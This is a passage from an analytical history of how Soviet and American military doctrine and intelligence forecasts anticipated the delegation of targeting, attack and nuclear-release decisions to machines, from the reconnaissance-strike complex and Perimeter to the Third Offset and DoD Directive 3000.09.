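The American analysts were sceptical about another part of Soviet doctrine, the operational manoeuvre group. Under the heading "Theory Versus Practice", they warned that any commander would find such deep, fast operations extremely difficult because he would have to control, supply and inform units scattered far behind enemy lines. The declassified text contains no such warning about the complex, which depended on computers and data links that Soviet officers had been complaining about since 1968.

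The analysts were more specific about hardware. They expected the SS-23, a ballistic missile accurate to about 50 metres, to make Soviet missiles a growing danger to airfields between 1985 and 1995. They expected the air forces to widely adopt digital data links connected to onboard computers and displays. They thought long-range cruise missiles would probably be accurate to 10 to 30 metres by the early 1990s, but declined to guess whether the Soviets would fit them with conventional warheads. They expected future air operations to differ from current ones "only by degree". That same year, Ogarkov predicted a tenfold rise in the power of conventional arms.

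The agencies issued CIA's *Trends and Developments in Warsaw Pact Theater Forces and Doctrine* in February 1989, after Gorbachev had announced that within two years he would cut 500,000 troops, 14.2 percent of defence spending and 19.5 percent of arms production. The analysts understood Soviet military thought well. They reported that Soviet officers thought a European war might be long and conventional, and believed some conventional weapons were approaching the destructiveness of small nuclear ones. Both ideas are recognisably Ogarkov's.

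Yet the analysts judged that most new weapons up to 2000 would be "evolutionary improvements" on existing types, and did not conclude that a Soviet precision-strike force was on its way. They expected the generals to accept this until the mid-1990s in the hope that Gorbachev's reforms would give them better technology later. Reconnaissance-strike complexes and automated command do not appear in the key judgments. A budget announcement had changed the forecast, and the analysts gave it more weight than anything the General Staff had written.

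American intelligence agencies disagreed about whom Gorbachev's doctrine of "reasonable sufficiency" was meant to influence. The majority thought he had introduced it mainly to win control over military spending. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency thought its main purpose was to prepare arms-reduction proposals and weaken support for NATO's modernisation, and expected the Soviets to return to their old habits if it failed.

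| Forecast | What followed | Main reason for any gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1984: SS-23 missiles increasingly threaten airfields, 1985–95 | Moscow agreed in 1987 to destroy them | Arms control |
| 1984: air forces adopt digital data links on a large scale | Vego found hardly any broad computer networks in Soviet forces in 1990 | Overestimate of Soviet electronics |
| 1989: mostly evolutionary improvements up to 2000 | Broadly correct | None |
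| 1989: a solid-fuelled successor to the Scud | Russia fielded the Iskander in 2006 | Collapse, after the loss of the SS-23 |
| 1989: the Warsaw Pact remains the world's largest military force through the 1990s | The Pact and the Soviet Union both dissolved in 1991 | Collapse |

The Soviet collapse explains the last two rows but not the lack of networks. Vego described that lack while the Soviet Union still existed, so American intelligence had misjudged the networks.

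In February 1989, American intelligence analysts did not foresee that the Soviet state would be gone in under three years. Bruce Berkowitz, who with colleagues interviewed most of the officials who had worked on the question, still judged the agencies "generally good and sometimes outstanding" at anticipating its decline and collapse, though those officials had an interest in that verdict. However, the majority in 1989 did see that money would limit Soviet forces, which was the more useful insight.

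Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former CIA analyst, makes a different criticism in the CIA's *Watching the Bear*. He writes that, with rare exceptions, American estimates never considered that Soviet plans might partly be a reaction to American ones. The 1984 passage on the complex is one of the exceptions.

### What Soviet officials said afterwards

John Hines, a former US Army officer, spent about nine years among these analysts and left dissatisfied with how they handled evidence. Beginning in 1990, he went to Moscow to question the people they had been writing about. He was working for BDM, a defence contractor, with funding from the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. That office was also developing the Soviet idea of a military revolution for American use in a 1992 paper.

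*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) compares American readings of Soviet strategy with what 22 former Soviet officials and analysts said in interviews. The interviewees included Marshal Akhromeev, General Danilevich, officers of the Strategic Rocket Forces, weapons designers and Communist Party Central Committee staff. Seven Americans, including the former defence secretaries Harold Brown and James Schlesinger, described what they had believed at the time. Hines asked everyone the same questions where he could, tried to interview people alone and went back to the best informed over three or four years. His doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995), explains the method and the American mistakes at greater length.

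He found that most American analysts had the basics right. The Soviet leadership wanted to avoid nuclear war, doubted that the country would survive one and meant to keep any European war conventional for as long as possible. When the analysts erred, they more often overestimated Soviet aggressiveness than underestimated it.

American analysts' largest mistake was to assume that the armed forces decided what weapons they needed and industry supplied them, as in the United States. Soviet witnesses described the reverse. The Soviet Union at one point fielded up to 12 types of intercontinental missile, largely to avoid slighting any design bureau. Defence Minister Ustinov once took a few dozen missiles that the army did not need after a factory director asked him how the factory would otherwise "feed the workers". American analysts had interpreted surplus missiles as a reserve for a long nuclear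 war.

This evidence weakens the idea that doctrine constrains procurement more than conduct. General Gelii Batenin, who had worked for Akhromeev, gave Hines an even stronger example. He said that in the spring of 1987 many on the General Staff believed they finally had every component for deep operations against NATO. Gorbachev had a copy of Danilevich's secret guide to such operations but never read it, and that December he signed the treaty that removed the missiles on which the plan relied. Vego's description of their computers also suggests that Batenin's colleagues were overconfident, so even insiders could believe the force was ready when only the theory was complete.

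Hines blames several habits for the misreadings. Some analysts assumed that Soviet leaders all agreed, and dismissed as propaganda any text that didn't fit. Some quoted statements from the 1950s and 1960s as if they were still in force in the 1980s. Others used Soviet doctrine to argue about American strategy, and those who wanted the United States to prepare to fight a nuclear war concluded that the Soviet Union was already doing so. Some translators supported this reading by rendering *voina*, the ordinary Russian word for war, as "war-fighting".

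Hines is hardest on Team B, a group of outside experts whom the CIA's director invited in 1976 to write a rival estimate. The group concluded that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) defends the group for exposing real faults in official analysis, including mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that an adversary thinks the way one does. Hines argues that Team B made the same mistake in another form, by attributing to the Soviets the strategy its members wanted for America. The group was right to warn against mirror-imaging, but the interviews are strong evidence against its conclusion about Soviet leaders.

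The interviews also give a rare measure of the delay between a decision on doctrine and the ability to carry it out. In 1969 the Defence Council, the top body for military policy, accepted in principle that Soviet missiles should be able to launch while an enemy attack was still in flight. Command and launch systems could not do this until 1979, and the option entered formal plans no earlier than about 1981. A forecast of quick adoption based on the 1969 decision would have been wrong by a decade.

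All this rests on memory. Officers who had lost budget fights to the industrialists had reason to exaggerate industry's power, and Andrew Marshall, who ran the office that paid for the study, was not persuaded that industry had been so powerful, according to *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009). Hines could not check the testimony against Soviet defence archives, which were practically closed for the years after 1963. Many witnesses disliked tape recorders, so some records come from notes or from Hines's recollection. Two witnesses, Vitalii Kataev and Viktor Surikov, also helped him arrange other interviews and work out who had held power. Even so, where witnesses from rival institutions agree, their testimony is better evidence of intentions than published doctrine, though they disagree about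 nuclear release.

### Perimeter

Soviet specialists doubted that the country could strike back after an American first strike. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had headed the rocket forces' science committee, calculated that only 2 percent of Soviet missiles would launch. The rocket forces' institute estimated 10 percent. A single military cable connected Moscow with the Far East.

Part of the remedy was a set of command missiles in heavily protected silos, which would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the intercontinental missiles. Perimeter, which Soviet officials also called the Dead Hand, was to guarantee that the command missiles flew even if the leadership was dead. Kataev, a former Central Committee official, described it to Hines in outline:

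1. In an extreme crisis, the leadership would lift a central block on launching.
2. Sensors would then watch for signs of nuclear explosions, such as light, ground shock and radiation.
3. If the sensors registered an attack, the command missiles would launch and pass on the order to retaliate.

The leadership could also launch the command missiles itself, if warning came too late for normal procedures.

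Kataev said that the automatic part was working by the late 1970s. General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been in charge of control systems for the rocket forces, also said that it was deployed by then. He stressed that someone had to decide to switch it on, but said that no living person then needed to press a button. Surikov, who said that he and his staff had designed the trigger, told Hines and colleagues that Akhromeev rejected it on Korobushin's advice and that it "was never realized". Danilevich said that the Soviets had stopped work on such triggers because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Korobushin is thus reported to have advised against a system that he himself said was deployed. The dates also conflict, because Hines places Akhromeev's rejection after September 1984, years after the system was supposedly in service.

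Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, later said that Moscow rejected a fully automatic design and fielded one in which a small duty crew in a deep bunker made the final decision. That would explain much of the disagreement, because Surikov and Danilevich could have been describing the rejected design, and Kataev and Korobushin the fielded one. But it doesn't explain Korobushin's claim that no living person was needed. Hines concluded that the command missiles were very probably in service and that the trigger had reached the design stage and possibly a prototype. Steven Zaloga and Bruce Blair, two Western specialists whom Burr and Savranskaya cite, believe that the system became operational with an automatic trigger.

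On the five-level scale, the dispute is between level 5, if no crew had to approve the launch, and level 3, if one did. The practical difference might be smaller, because a crew that was cut off from its commanders and could see only sensor readings would have little basis for overruling those readings.

Western analysts learned of the trigger from people, not from doctrine. Korobushin told Hines about it in December 1992, and Blair described it in the *New York Times* in October 1993, both after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Soviet officers' writings and statements about nuclear control pointed away from delegation. The General Staff Academy lecture of 1968 left nuclear release to people. In another release of the interviews, OSD Net Assessment's *The Crowded Path to Unlimited Soviet Arsenals*, Akhromeev says the General Staff sought absolute control over the weapons from the early 1970s.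 Central control is compatible with delegating to a machine, because a machine that carries out a decision the leaders have already made spares them from giving launch authority to generals in the field. But few readers of a doctrine of tight central control would have predicted a machine that might launch by itself.

The motive was also hard to see. In *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict*, a mid-1980s estimate of Soviet strategic forces, CIA analysts admitted that they generally did not know how the Soviets would judge their own capabilities. They lacked figures like Kalashnikov's 2 percent.

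### Case record

- Date of the text: for precision strike, the Soviet writings of 1979 to 1984, which American analysts used in the estimates of 1984 and 1989. For nuclear release, no known published text described an automatic trigger; the secret decision of 1969 on launching under attack is the nearest thing.
- Level it implied: level 2 or 3 for targeting. For nuclear release, no higher than level 2.
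- Date and level of what the state fielded: for targeting, probably level 1 in most of the ground forces in 1990. For nuclear release, command missiles by the mid-to-late 1970s, and then either an automatic trigger at level 5, a duty crew at level 3, or no trigger at all.
- Verdict: early for precision strike. No prior text for nuclear release.
- Best rival explanation: for precision strike, money and electronics, which the 1989 analysts partly saw. For Perimeter, fear of a surprise attack combined with poor communications. An analyst who knew how few missiles the Soviets expected to launch after a first strike would have had better grounds for suspecting such a system than one who had read all their published doctrine.

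## The American offset strategies, 1975–2018

An offset strategy is an American plan to make up for an opponent's numbers or gains with better technology. William Perry and Paul Kaminski coined the term in the 1970s for their own programme at the Pentagon. Later officials also applied it to American strategy in the 1950s, and in 2014 they announced a third offset strategy. The weapons that Perry's programme produced resembled the reconnaissance-strike complex of Soviet theory, but the Americans built the parts before anyone in Washington had much of a theory about them. The 2014 strategy centred on artificial intelligence, and its main advocate also predicted which governments would let machines decide.

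That advocate was Robert Work, who became deputy secretary of defence in 2014. He often told the history of the earlier offsets, including in the Brookings Institution's *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (2016), the transcript of a public event. In his account, President Eisenhower's planners said that NATO would need 92 divisions to deter the Soviet Union without nuclear weapons. Eisenhower thought this far too expensive and relied on battlefield nuclear weapons instead. In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), he recalled that the US Army reorganised its divisions for nuclear battle in 1956 and gave up in 1961 because the technology was not good enough. The Army meant to let battalion commanders fire a small nuclear missile, the Davy Crockett, on their own authority.

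### Weapons first, theory later

By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had matched the United States in long-range nuclear weapons, and the threat to use small ones in Germany was no longer credible. In 1973 the Pentagon began a study called the Long Range Research and Development Planning Program. Its members favoured conventional weapons that would hardly ever miss, rather than smaller nuclear warheads or neutron bombs that would be easier to use. According to *The Evolution of Precision Strike* (Watts 2013), the final report of February 1975 argued that precise conventional weapons could replace nuclear ones in "a wide range of circumstances". It also proposed arming remotely piloted aircraft, which would use guided weapons to get through enemy air defences and then crash into the target if it was a major one, such as an oil refinery.

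The Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 had made the problem more urgent. Robert Tomes, a historian of American military innovation, writes in *The Cold War Offset Strategy* (War on the Rocks) that the two sides lost more armour and artillery than the US Army had in Europe. Egyptian infantry had stopped Israeli tanks with cheap guided missiles, and Soviet-made air defences had worked well against Israeli aircraft. General DePuy concluded in 1974: "What can be seen, can be hit. What can be hit can be killed."

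In 1978 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the Pentagon, started Assault Breaker to find out whether American forces could destroy moving tanks far behind the front. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* describes most of the parts, and Watts gives the ranges. They were to work together like this:

1. An airborne radar called Pave Mover detects a column of tanks and tracks it.
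2. A missile carries a load of small anti-tank weapons towards the column. DARPA tested two missiles, Martin Marietta's T-16, which was based on the Patriot and could fly 100 kilometres, and Vought's T-22, which could fly 120.
3. The radar guides the missile by data link while the tanks keep moving.
4. The missile releases its submunitions, which steer themselves at individual vehicles. There were two types, Avco's Skeet and a miniature missile from General Dynamics.

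Component tests began in 1979. Tomes dates the successful demonstration to late 1981, while Watts says that tests at the White Sands range in New Mexico had shown the idea was feasible by December 1982. Both can be right if the tests continued after the first success. Tomes also puts the target tanks 90 miles (about 145 kilometres) away, which is farther than either missile could fly.

The Soviet general Vorobyov wrote in 1985 that Assault Breaker needed six to ten minutes to find and destroy a target. Vego later gave the same figure for Soviet complexes, so he may have mistaken another American number for a Soviet one.

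Assault Breaker delegated very little to machines. People chose which column to attack and ordered the launch, but each submunition then selected its own vehicle from those nearby. On the five-level scale the submunitions acted alone, but only for a few seconds and only against the column a person had chosen.

### AirLand Battle and the plan to strike follow-on forces

The US Army rewrote its main operations manual in 1976 and again in 1982, when it adopted the AirLand Battle doctrine. Under the 1982 edition, commanders were to attack the Soviet second wave deep in its own rear while fighting the first wave at the front. The Association of the United States Army (AUSA) judged that the Army needed 13 years and three editions, the last in 1986, to get this doctrine right enough.

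NATO's version was Follow-on Forces Attack. General Bernard Rogers, the alliance's supreme commander in Europe, wanted to hit Warsaw Pact reinforcements while they were still 24, 48 or 72 hours from the front. Armies and air forces would strike together up to about 150 kilometres deep, and aircraft alone would strike up to about 300.

NATO adopted FOFA in 1984, although historians disagree about the date. Tomes places the decision in November 1984. *Soviet Responses to FOFA* (1987), a chapter in a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, also gives 1984 and attributes the decision to the Defence Planning Committee. It reproduces a cartoon attacking the decision from the Soviet army newspaper *Red Star*, dated 13 November 1984, so the decision can't have been made in 1986. Watts writes that NATO's military committee endorsed the idea in 1986, which may be because he cites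 a July 1986 report from the same congressional office.

It is less certain whether Assault Breaker produced these doctrines. Tomes thinks that Rogers built on the demonstration. Richard Van Atta, an analyst who studied DARPA's record, listed competing verdicts in *Technology Convergence and Disruptive Technology* (2003), including the claim that Assault Breaker "had no impact on AirLand Battle". DARPA started its programme four years before the 1982 manual, so it could have influenced the manual, but the Army also had its own reasons for wanting to fight deep. Some of the thinking came from Soviet theorists of the 1920s, whom American officers had been reading.

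The prototypes came first, then the doctrine, and then the weapons that ordinary units received. In 1984 NATO still lacked suitable ground-launched missiles and could not track moving vehicles at night or through cloud. American forces first used the two capabilities together in the 1991 Gulf War, when the E-8 JSTARS, an aircraft developed from Pave Mover, monitored the ground while the Army fired about 30 of its new ATACMS missiles.

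Those missiles still lacked the most autonomous part, the self-guiding submunitions. Each one scattered 950 unguided bomblets over an area. A later version carried 13 submunitions that detected vehicles by sound and steered themselves into the weakest points, but each round cost about $1.7 million, and the Army had only 75 in 2007. The Army bought very few self-guiding submunitions, although they had worked in tests by 1982. Skeet did survive in an air-dropped weapon.

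Dima Adamsky argues in *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs* that the Americans lacked a theory that guided weapons had changed war. The Pentagon treated them as a way to make existing forces more effective and did not ask whether it should reorganise those forces. Perry had said in 1978 that precision weapons "have the potential for revolutionizing warfare", but he was mostly describing a technical lead that the Soviets could not match.

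The historian Azar Gat objects that American and NATO planners developed their doctrines in the 1970s, at the same time as the Soviet theorists, and designed them for the new weapons. Adamsky accepts the chronology but replies that the American ideas were still immature. His reply seems fair, because a manual that explains how to attack a second wave of tanks offers a much narrower theory than Ogarkov's.

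### How the Soviet theory reached Washington

The Soviet theory reached the Pentagon through Andrew Marshall's Office of Net Assessment, a staff of about a dozen who compared American and Soviet strength over the long term. Marshall preferred to read Soviet military writing himself rather than rely on intelligence summaries. Many other officials had the same translations but drew the simpler lesson that the United States should spend more on any weapon that worried Moscow.

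In 1988 Marshall and the economist Charles Wolf led a group of experts who compared Soviet and American thinking. They found that experts on both sides listed roughly the same important technologies, but that the Soviets had worked through the consequences more systematically. In December 1990, with the Warsaw Pact falling apart, Marshall told Andrew Krepinevich to stop working on the military balance in Europe and study the revolution that Soviet theorists had been describing.

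Krepinevich's assessment began to circulate in July 1992. He argued that a military revolution was under way and would change war as deeply as the tank, strategic bomber and aircraft carrier had between 1918 and 1939. He compared the Gulf War to the battle of Cambrai in 1917, where the British first used tanks on a large scale, because both showed what a new weapon could do before anyone had learned to use it well. He and Marshall thought that new ways of fighting and organising would give a longer-lasting advantage than the technology itself. A fuller version of the assessment followed in July 1993, and by then several Pentagon task forces were studying the subject.

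A theory written in Moscow shaped American thinking after the United States had already built and used the weapons. It came too late to predict what American forces would get, and was much too early as a forecast of what other countries would get.

In August 1993 Marshall suggested that long-range precision strike might become "the dominant operational approach" for major powers. Many American observers assumed it would spread quickly, since armies tend to copy what works. During the 1990s most Pentagon war games on the subject pitted the United States against an equal opponent with its own reconnaissance-strike complexes.

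Twenty years later Watts, who had served two tours in Marshall's office and was assessing a forecast by former colleagues, found that long-range precision strike was still "a virtual monopoly of the U.S. military". His finding depends on an unusual definition of "long-range", which covers any strike that needs a network able to find and hit a target in nearly real time. A drone strike on a Taliban leader in Pakistan qualified even though the drone released its missile close to the target, because the crew was in Nevada and depended on satellite links. The definition excluded an American stealth aircraft's bombing of Baghdad's telephone exchange in 1991, because planners had chosen the building in advance.

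Watts offered two reasons for the slow spread:

- Other countries had less need of it, or less money. The United States fights far from home and had spent a decade hunting individual insurgents. Russia had the technical ability but no money after the Cold War, and its wars in Chechnya and Georgia had not required it. Britain and France had the ability too, but were unwilling to pay.
- It is very hard to do. Sensors, guided weapons, satellite navigation and command networks all have to work together under fire. In 1991 American forces had virtually no success against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, even when a launcher had just given itself away by firing.

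The second reason is more useful for forecasting because Krepinevich anticipated it in 1993, when he wrote that connecting the networks would be the hardest part. The Soviet effort had also failed at that step. The first reason is harder to use in advance because a state's needs can change quickly.

Work soon disagreed about the monopoly. At Brookings in December 2016, he said that Russia and China had reached rough parity in guided weapons and the networks behind them. A year earlier, he had pointed to Russian missile strikes in Syria, launched from ships, submarines and bombers. By Watts's definition, such strikes against fixed targets prove little. Work had a stronger example from eastern Ukraine, where Ukrainian commanders reported that massed artillery hit them within minutes of their switching on a radio. That is a reconnaissance-strike complex at short range, and Watts had expected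 short-range precision weapons to spread rapidly.

### A weapon the Air Force declined to buy

This spread of precision did not require machines to decide anything. The armed drones that the United States began using after the September 2001 attacks had human crews who chose when to fire. Watts describes one programme that would have left more of the decision to machines.

DARPA and the Air Force developed the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, a robotic aircraft weighing about 100 pounds (45 kilograms). It would search an area of 50 to 100 square kilometres with a laser sensor, identify a target such as a missile launcher and destroy it by crashing into it, which puts it at level 5 for attack. It was a sensible response to the failed hunt for the Scuds, because a launcher that can leave within minutes might be gone before a person could approve a strike.

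The Air Force chose not to buy the weapon. According to Watts, its leaders had qualms about losing human oversight, even over so small an area. The Army adopted a version for one of its own missile programmes, which it cancelled in 2010. Watts cites no documents for the Air Force's reasoning, and services drop weapons for many reasons, including cost. Still, the technology was well advanced and the military need was real, so an analyst who had looked only at those two factors would have wrongly forecast that the Air Force would buy the weapon.

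Watts added that it remained to be seen whether America's potential adversaries would have the same qualms.

### The Third Offset

Chuck Hagel, then secretary of defence, announced the Third Offset Strategy in November 2014. His successor, Ashton Carter, kept it, and Robert Work, the deputy secretary, ran it. As in the 1970s, the reasoning was that an opponent had caught up, this time in guided weapons, and the United States needed something new to restore its lead. After about 18 months of studies, the Pentagon settled on artificial intelligence and autonomy.

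Work set out five building blocks in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum*, a transcript from 7 November 2015, and again in his speech that December. Each of them delegates something different:

- **Learning machines** would respond to cyber attacks, radio jamming and incoming missiles faster than a person can.
- **Human-machine collaboration** would help people decide. One of his examples was a chess tournament in 2005 in which two amateurs with three personal computers beat grandmasters and supercomputers.
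- **Assisted human operations** would give soldiers wearable electronics and perhaps powered suits.
- **Human-machine combat teaming** would pair crewed and uncrewed vehicles, as the Army already did with Apache helicopters and Gray Eagle drones.
- **Autonomous weapons** would keep working when an enemy jammed satellite navigation or attacked their software.

Work called the five, joined on one network, "the reconnaissance strike complex of the 21st Century". In his example, a ship fires seven missiles at an enemy group. One climbs to observe the enemy's defenses, detects something new and sends back what it found. A learning machine suggests a change, the mission commander decides whether to adopt it, and new software goes into the next seven missiles. This is level 2 for command because the commander still decides, though much of the process around that decision is automated. Work admitted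 that many people in the Pentagon doubted such a network could function or be kept safe.

In *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, Work told an audience in Brussels in April 2016 that humans "will always be the ones who make decisions on lethal force, period". He then allowed an exception for defence against a mass of incoming missiles, for which the US Navy's Aegis system had had an automatic setting since 1986. Israel's Iron Dome already calculated on its own which rockets would land on empty ground, and let them fall.

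Work's account of the fifth building block is harder to reconcile with that rule. In the December 2015 speech he first described the new weapons as "semi-autonomous" and a few minutes later as "autonomous". At Brookings a year later he recalled an American air commander in the Pacific in 1944 who told his pilots to attack a carrier if they found one, otherwise a battleship, otherwise a heavy cruiser, and so on down the list. Autonomous machines would get the same kind of order, he said, and "you trust the machine, the autonomous weapon system, to do it". Work thought this left a human in control, because a person had written the list. Such a weapon is level 5 on the five-level scale, because the machine searches and chooses which ship to hit. Earlier in the same conversation he had said that whenever "there's an offensive decision to engage lethally, a human will make the decision". The two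 statements are consistent only if writing the list counts as making the decision.

A foreign analyst reading these transcripts could therefore have found the same official, on the same afternoon, promising human control and describing a weapon that acts alone.

A journalist at that event also asked whether officers might come to trust a faulty computer the way some people follow their satellite navigation into lakes. Work answered that the services should choose commanders who treat the machine's advice as a set of options and then use their own experience. In his view, commanders who only did what the computer told them would add nothing, and the military might as well "go automatic".

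### Would authoritarian states delegate more?

Work used the same contrast to predict what America's rivals would do. In December 2015 he offered a "hypothesis" about authoritarian regimes that see people as "the weak link in the cog" and do not trust them. Such regimes, he said, "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". He expected democracies to do better by trusting their people, and young Americans who had grown up with computers to beat young people who had grown up with them in authoritarian countries.

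As evidence, he quoted Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff, as saying that it might soon be possible to create a fully robotic unit "capable of independently conducting military operations". He also cited the Soviet precedent, saying that full automation was "exactly the way the Soviets conceived of their reconnaissance strike complex".

By December 2016 he had softened the claim to "Authoritarian regimes may gravitate towards more delegation to machines." He had not softened his account of the Soviet evidence, and now called the Soviet complex "totally automatic".

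That evidence is weak, because the Soviet military dictionary called the complex automated, a word that Soviet officers used for systems with a commander still in charge. Work was also generally imprecise about the history. For example, he dated the Assault Breaker demonstration to 1977, a year before DARPA started the programme. Perimeter would have been better evidence, although witnesses still disagree about how automatic it was. A December 1984 article in *Moscow News*, part of a Soviet press campaign against NATO's new plan, would also have helped his case. According to the article, nobody could tell conventional cruise missiles from nuclear ones, so the side under attack would have to retaliate with nuclear weapons, which meant "a switchover to automatic well in advance". That phrase may hint at Perimeter, or it may only be a threat meant to frighten Europeans.

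Gerasimov's statement is evidence of interest in robotic units, but he gave no date, and a general who wants to impress NATO has good reason to make such a statement whether or not Russia will field them.

Work's argument still deserves a test, so it has to be stated in a form that could turn out false. Suppose an authoritarian state and a democracy have similar technology and face similar threats. If Work was right, the authoritarian state should field level 4 and 5 systems for offensive attack, targeting and command earlier, and in more units, than the democracy. The comparison excludes missile defence, cyber defence and electronic warfare because Work expected the United States to automate those too. Work was wrong if the two states move at the same pace or the democracy moves first.

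The same distrust can also lead to the opposite prediction. A ruler who fears a coup or an accidental war wants to be able to trace every shot back to an order. Software can fail, an enemy can tamper with it, and the ruler still has to trust the engineers who maintain it. Such a regime should keep its machines at level 2 or 3 and require approval from above, even when this slows its forces. On this view, a democracy whose commanders already let subordinates act on their own will find it easier to let machines do the same. The US Army was at least comfortable delegating to people in 1956, when it planned to give nuclear missiles to battalion commanders.

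The late Soviet record supports each prediction in part. *Soviet Responses to FOFA* found that Soviet officers, alarmed at how little time American weapons would leave them to decide, wanted more automation in their headquarters. They also began to encourage initiative among junior officers, down to platoon level, including unconventional solutions where no drill applied. The army had long discouraged such initiative. Work's hypothesis accounts for the interest in automation but not for the encouragement of initiative.

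He also allowed that competition might force an authoritarian army to give its people more initiative, which he said would make it more democratic in the long run and so help the United States as well. This makes his theory hard to test. Automation in Russia or China would confirm it, and a turn towards trusting soldiers would also fit it, so only a regime that did neither could count against it. A fair test has to rely on his first claim, that authoritarian states would turn to automation.

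A comparison between states also has to look at each kind of decision separately. An authoritarian government might let a drone choose its target in the last seconds of an attack and still refuse to let software plan a campaign. There are also very few cases to compare. The obvious ones, Russia and China, differ from the United States in wealth, geography and the wars they expect, as well as in how they are governed. By May 2020, Work himself said in CNAS's *Emerging Concepts in Joint Command and Control* that China and the United States were "starting from roughly the same position" on machines in command, although that leaves open how far each will go.

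### Case records

The second offset, 1975–1991:

- Date of the text: the planning study of February 1975, then AirLand Battle in 1982 and NATO's plan in November 1984.
- Level it implied: level 3 at most for attack, with people ordering each strike.
- Date and level of what the state fielded: the radar aircraft and the missiles in 1991, with people ordering the strikes. Submunitions that chose their own vehicles came later and in small numbers.
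- Verdict: hit, for the level of delegation. The doctrine came before the weapons reached units but after the engineers had shown that they could work.
- Best rival explanation: the test programme itself, together with the number of Soviet tanks. An analyst who had followed Assault Breaker would have learned most of this before NATO adopted its plan.

The 1992 assessment and the forecast of rapid spread:

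- Date of the text: July 1992 and July 1993.
- Level it implied: none that it fixed. The Soviet writing behind it implied level 2 or 3 for targeting.
- Date and level of what states fielded: the United States had real-time strikes by armed drones from 2001, with human crews deciding when to fire. No other state had come close by 2013.
- Verdict: early.
- Best rival explanation: need and money. Few other states fought distant wars that required such a network, and some that could have built one would not pay for it.

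The Third Offset, 2014–2018:

- Date of the text: the announcement of November 2014 and Work's speeches of 2015 and 2016.
- Level it implied: level 2 for command, human decisions for offensive attack, and level 4 for missile defence. The weapon with a list of ships would be level 5 for attack.
- Date and level of what the state fielded: automatic missile defence at sea since 1986, and teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft by 2015. Most of the rest consisted of demonstrations, which Work said in December 2016 had no money behind them to continue.
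- Verdict: late for missile defence and for the teams of aircraft. Work expected the remainder to take 10 or 15 years, so by 2018 it was not yet due.
- Best rival explanation: the speed of incoming missiles, which had pushed the Navy to automate its defences almost 30 years before anyone announced a Third Offset.

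## US policy and practice on autonomous weapons, 2012–2026

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, signed Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012, and a later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, reissued it on 25 January 2023. The directive deals specifically with weapons that choose what to attack. It is binding, unlike Robert Work's later speeches on the subject or the articles Soviet theorists wrote about automation. It is still a poor guide to how far the United States will delegate, even though a specific, binding order should predict this better than any other text, because in practice it allows almost any level of delegation if the right officials agree.

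### How the directive sorts weapons

The 2023 edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by who selects the target.

| Category | What the operator does | Level | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects each target or "specific target group"; the weapon may track, prioritise, time the shot and home in | Up to 3 | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Switches the weapon on, watches, and can stop it | 4 | Yes, except for certain kinds of defence |
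| Autonomous, unsupervised | Switches the weapon on | 5 | Yes, unless it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends largely on the phrase "specific target group", which covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. By that test, the Assault Breaker submunitions of the early 1980s would be semi-autonomous because a person had chosen the column, although each submunition picked its own vehicle. The weapon Work imagined, with a ranked list of ship types, would be autonomous and would need approval from senior Pentagon officials under his department's rules.

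A weapon's category can also depend on how people use it. Homing missiles that lock on only after launch count as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that the seeker will detect only the targets the crew selected. The same missile, fired into an area where the crew has seen nothing, would be selecting its own target.

### Human judgment and the senior review

US policy requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase was already in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). A US white paper of August 2018, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right amount of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of war and even functions of one weapon. The primer adds that human judgment means broader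 involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control. A commander who sends an autonomous swarm into a valley for an hour, knowing what it is designed to attack and who lives there, might satisfy the rule without seeing any of the targets.

Weapons in the autonomous categories go through a senior review unless an exemption applies:

1. Before formal development, three officials must approve: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for more input.
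2. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the one for research. The three then check test results, training, the legal review, and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves.
3. In cases of "urgent military need", any of these officials may ask the deputy secretary to waive the review.

The exemptions cover supervised weapons that protect crewed ships, vehicles and bases from sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire at objects and not at people. The 2023 edition extended them to weapons defending uncrewed vehicles. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed drones or any system that is not a weapon, such as software that draws up target lists.

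The directive also requires officials to verify, before a weapon is fielded, that adequate doctrine for it exists. The manual for a reviewed weapon therefore arrives at about the same time as the weapon and gives outsiders very little warning.

### What the directive does not require

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require human involvement in every decision to fire, although many people believe it does. Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the revision, told reporters that the text "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and called the new version "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the revision for keeping the ambiguities of the 2012 version.

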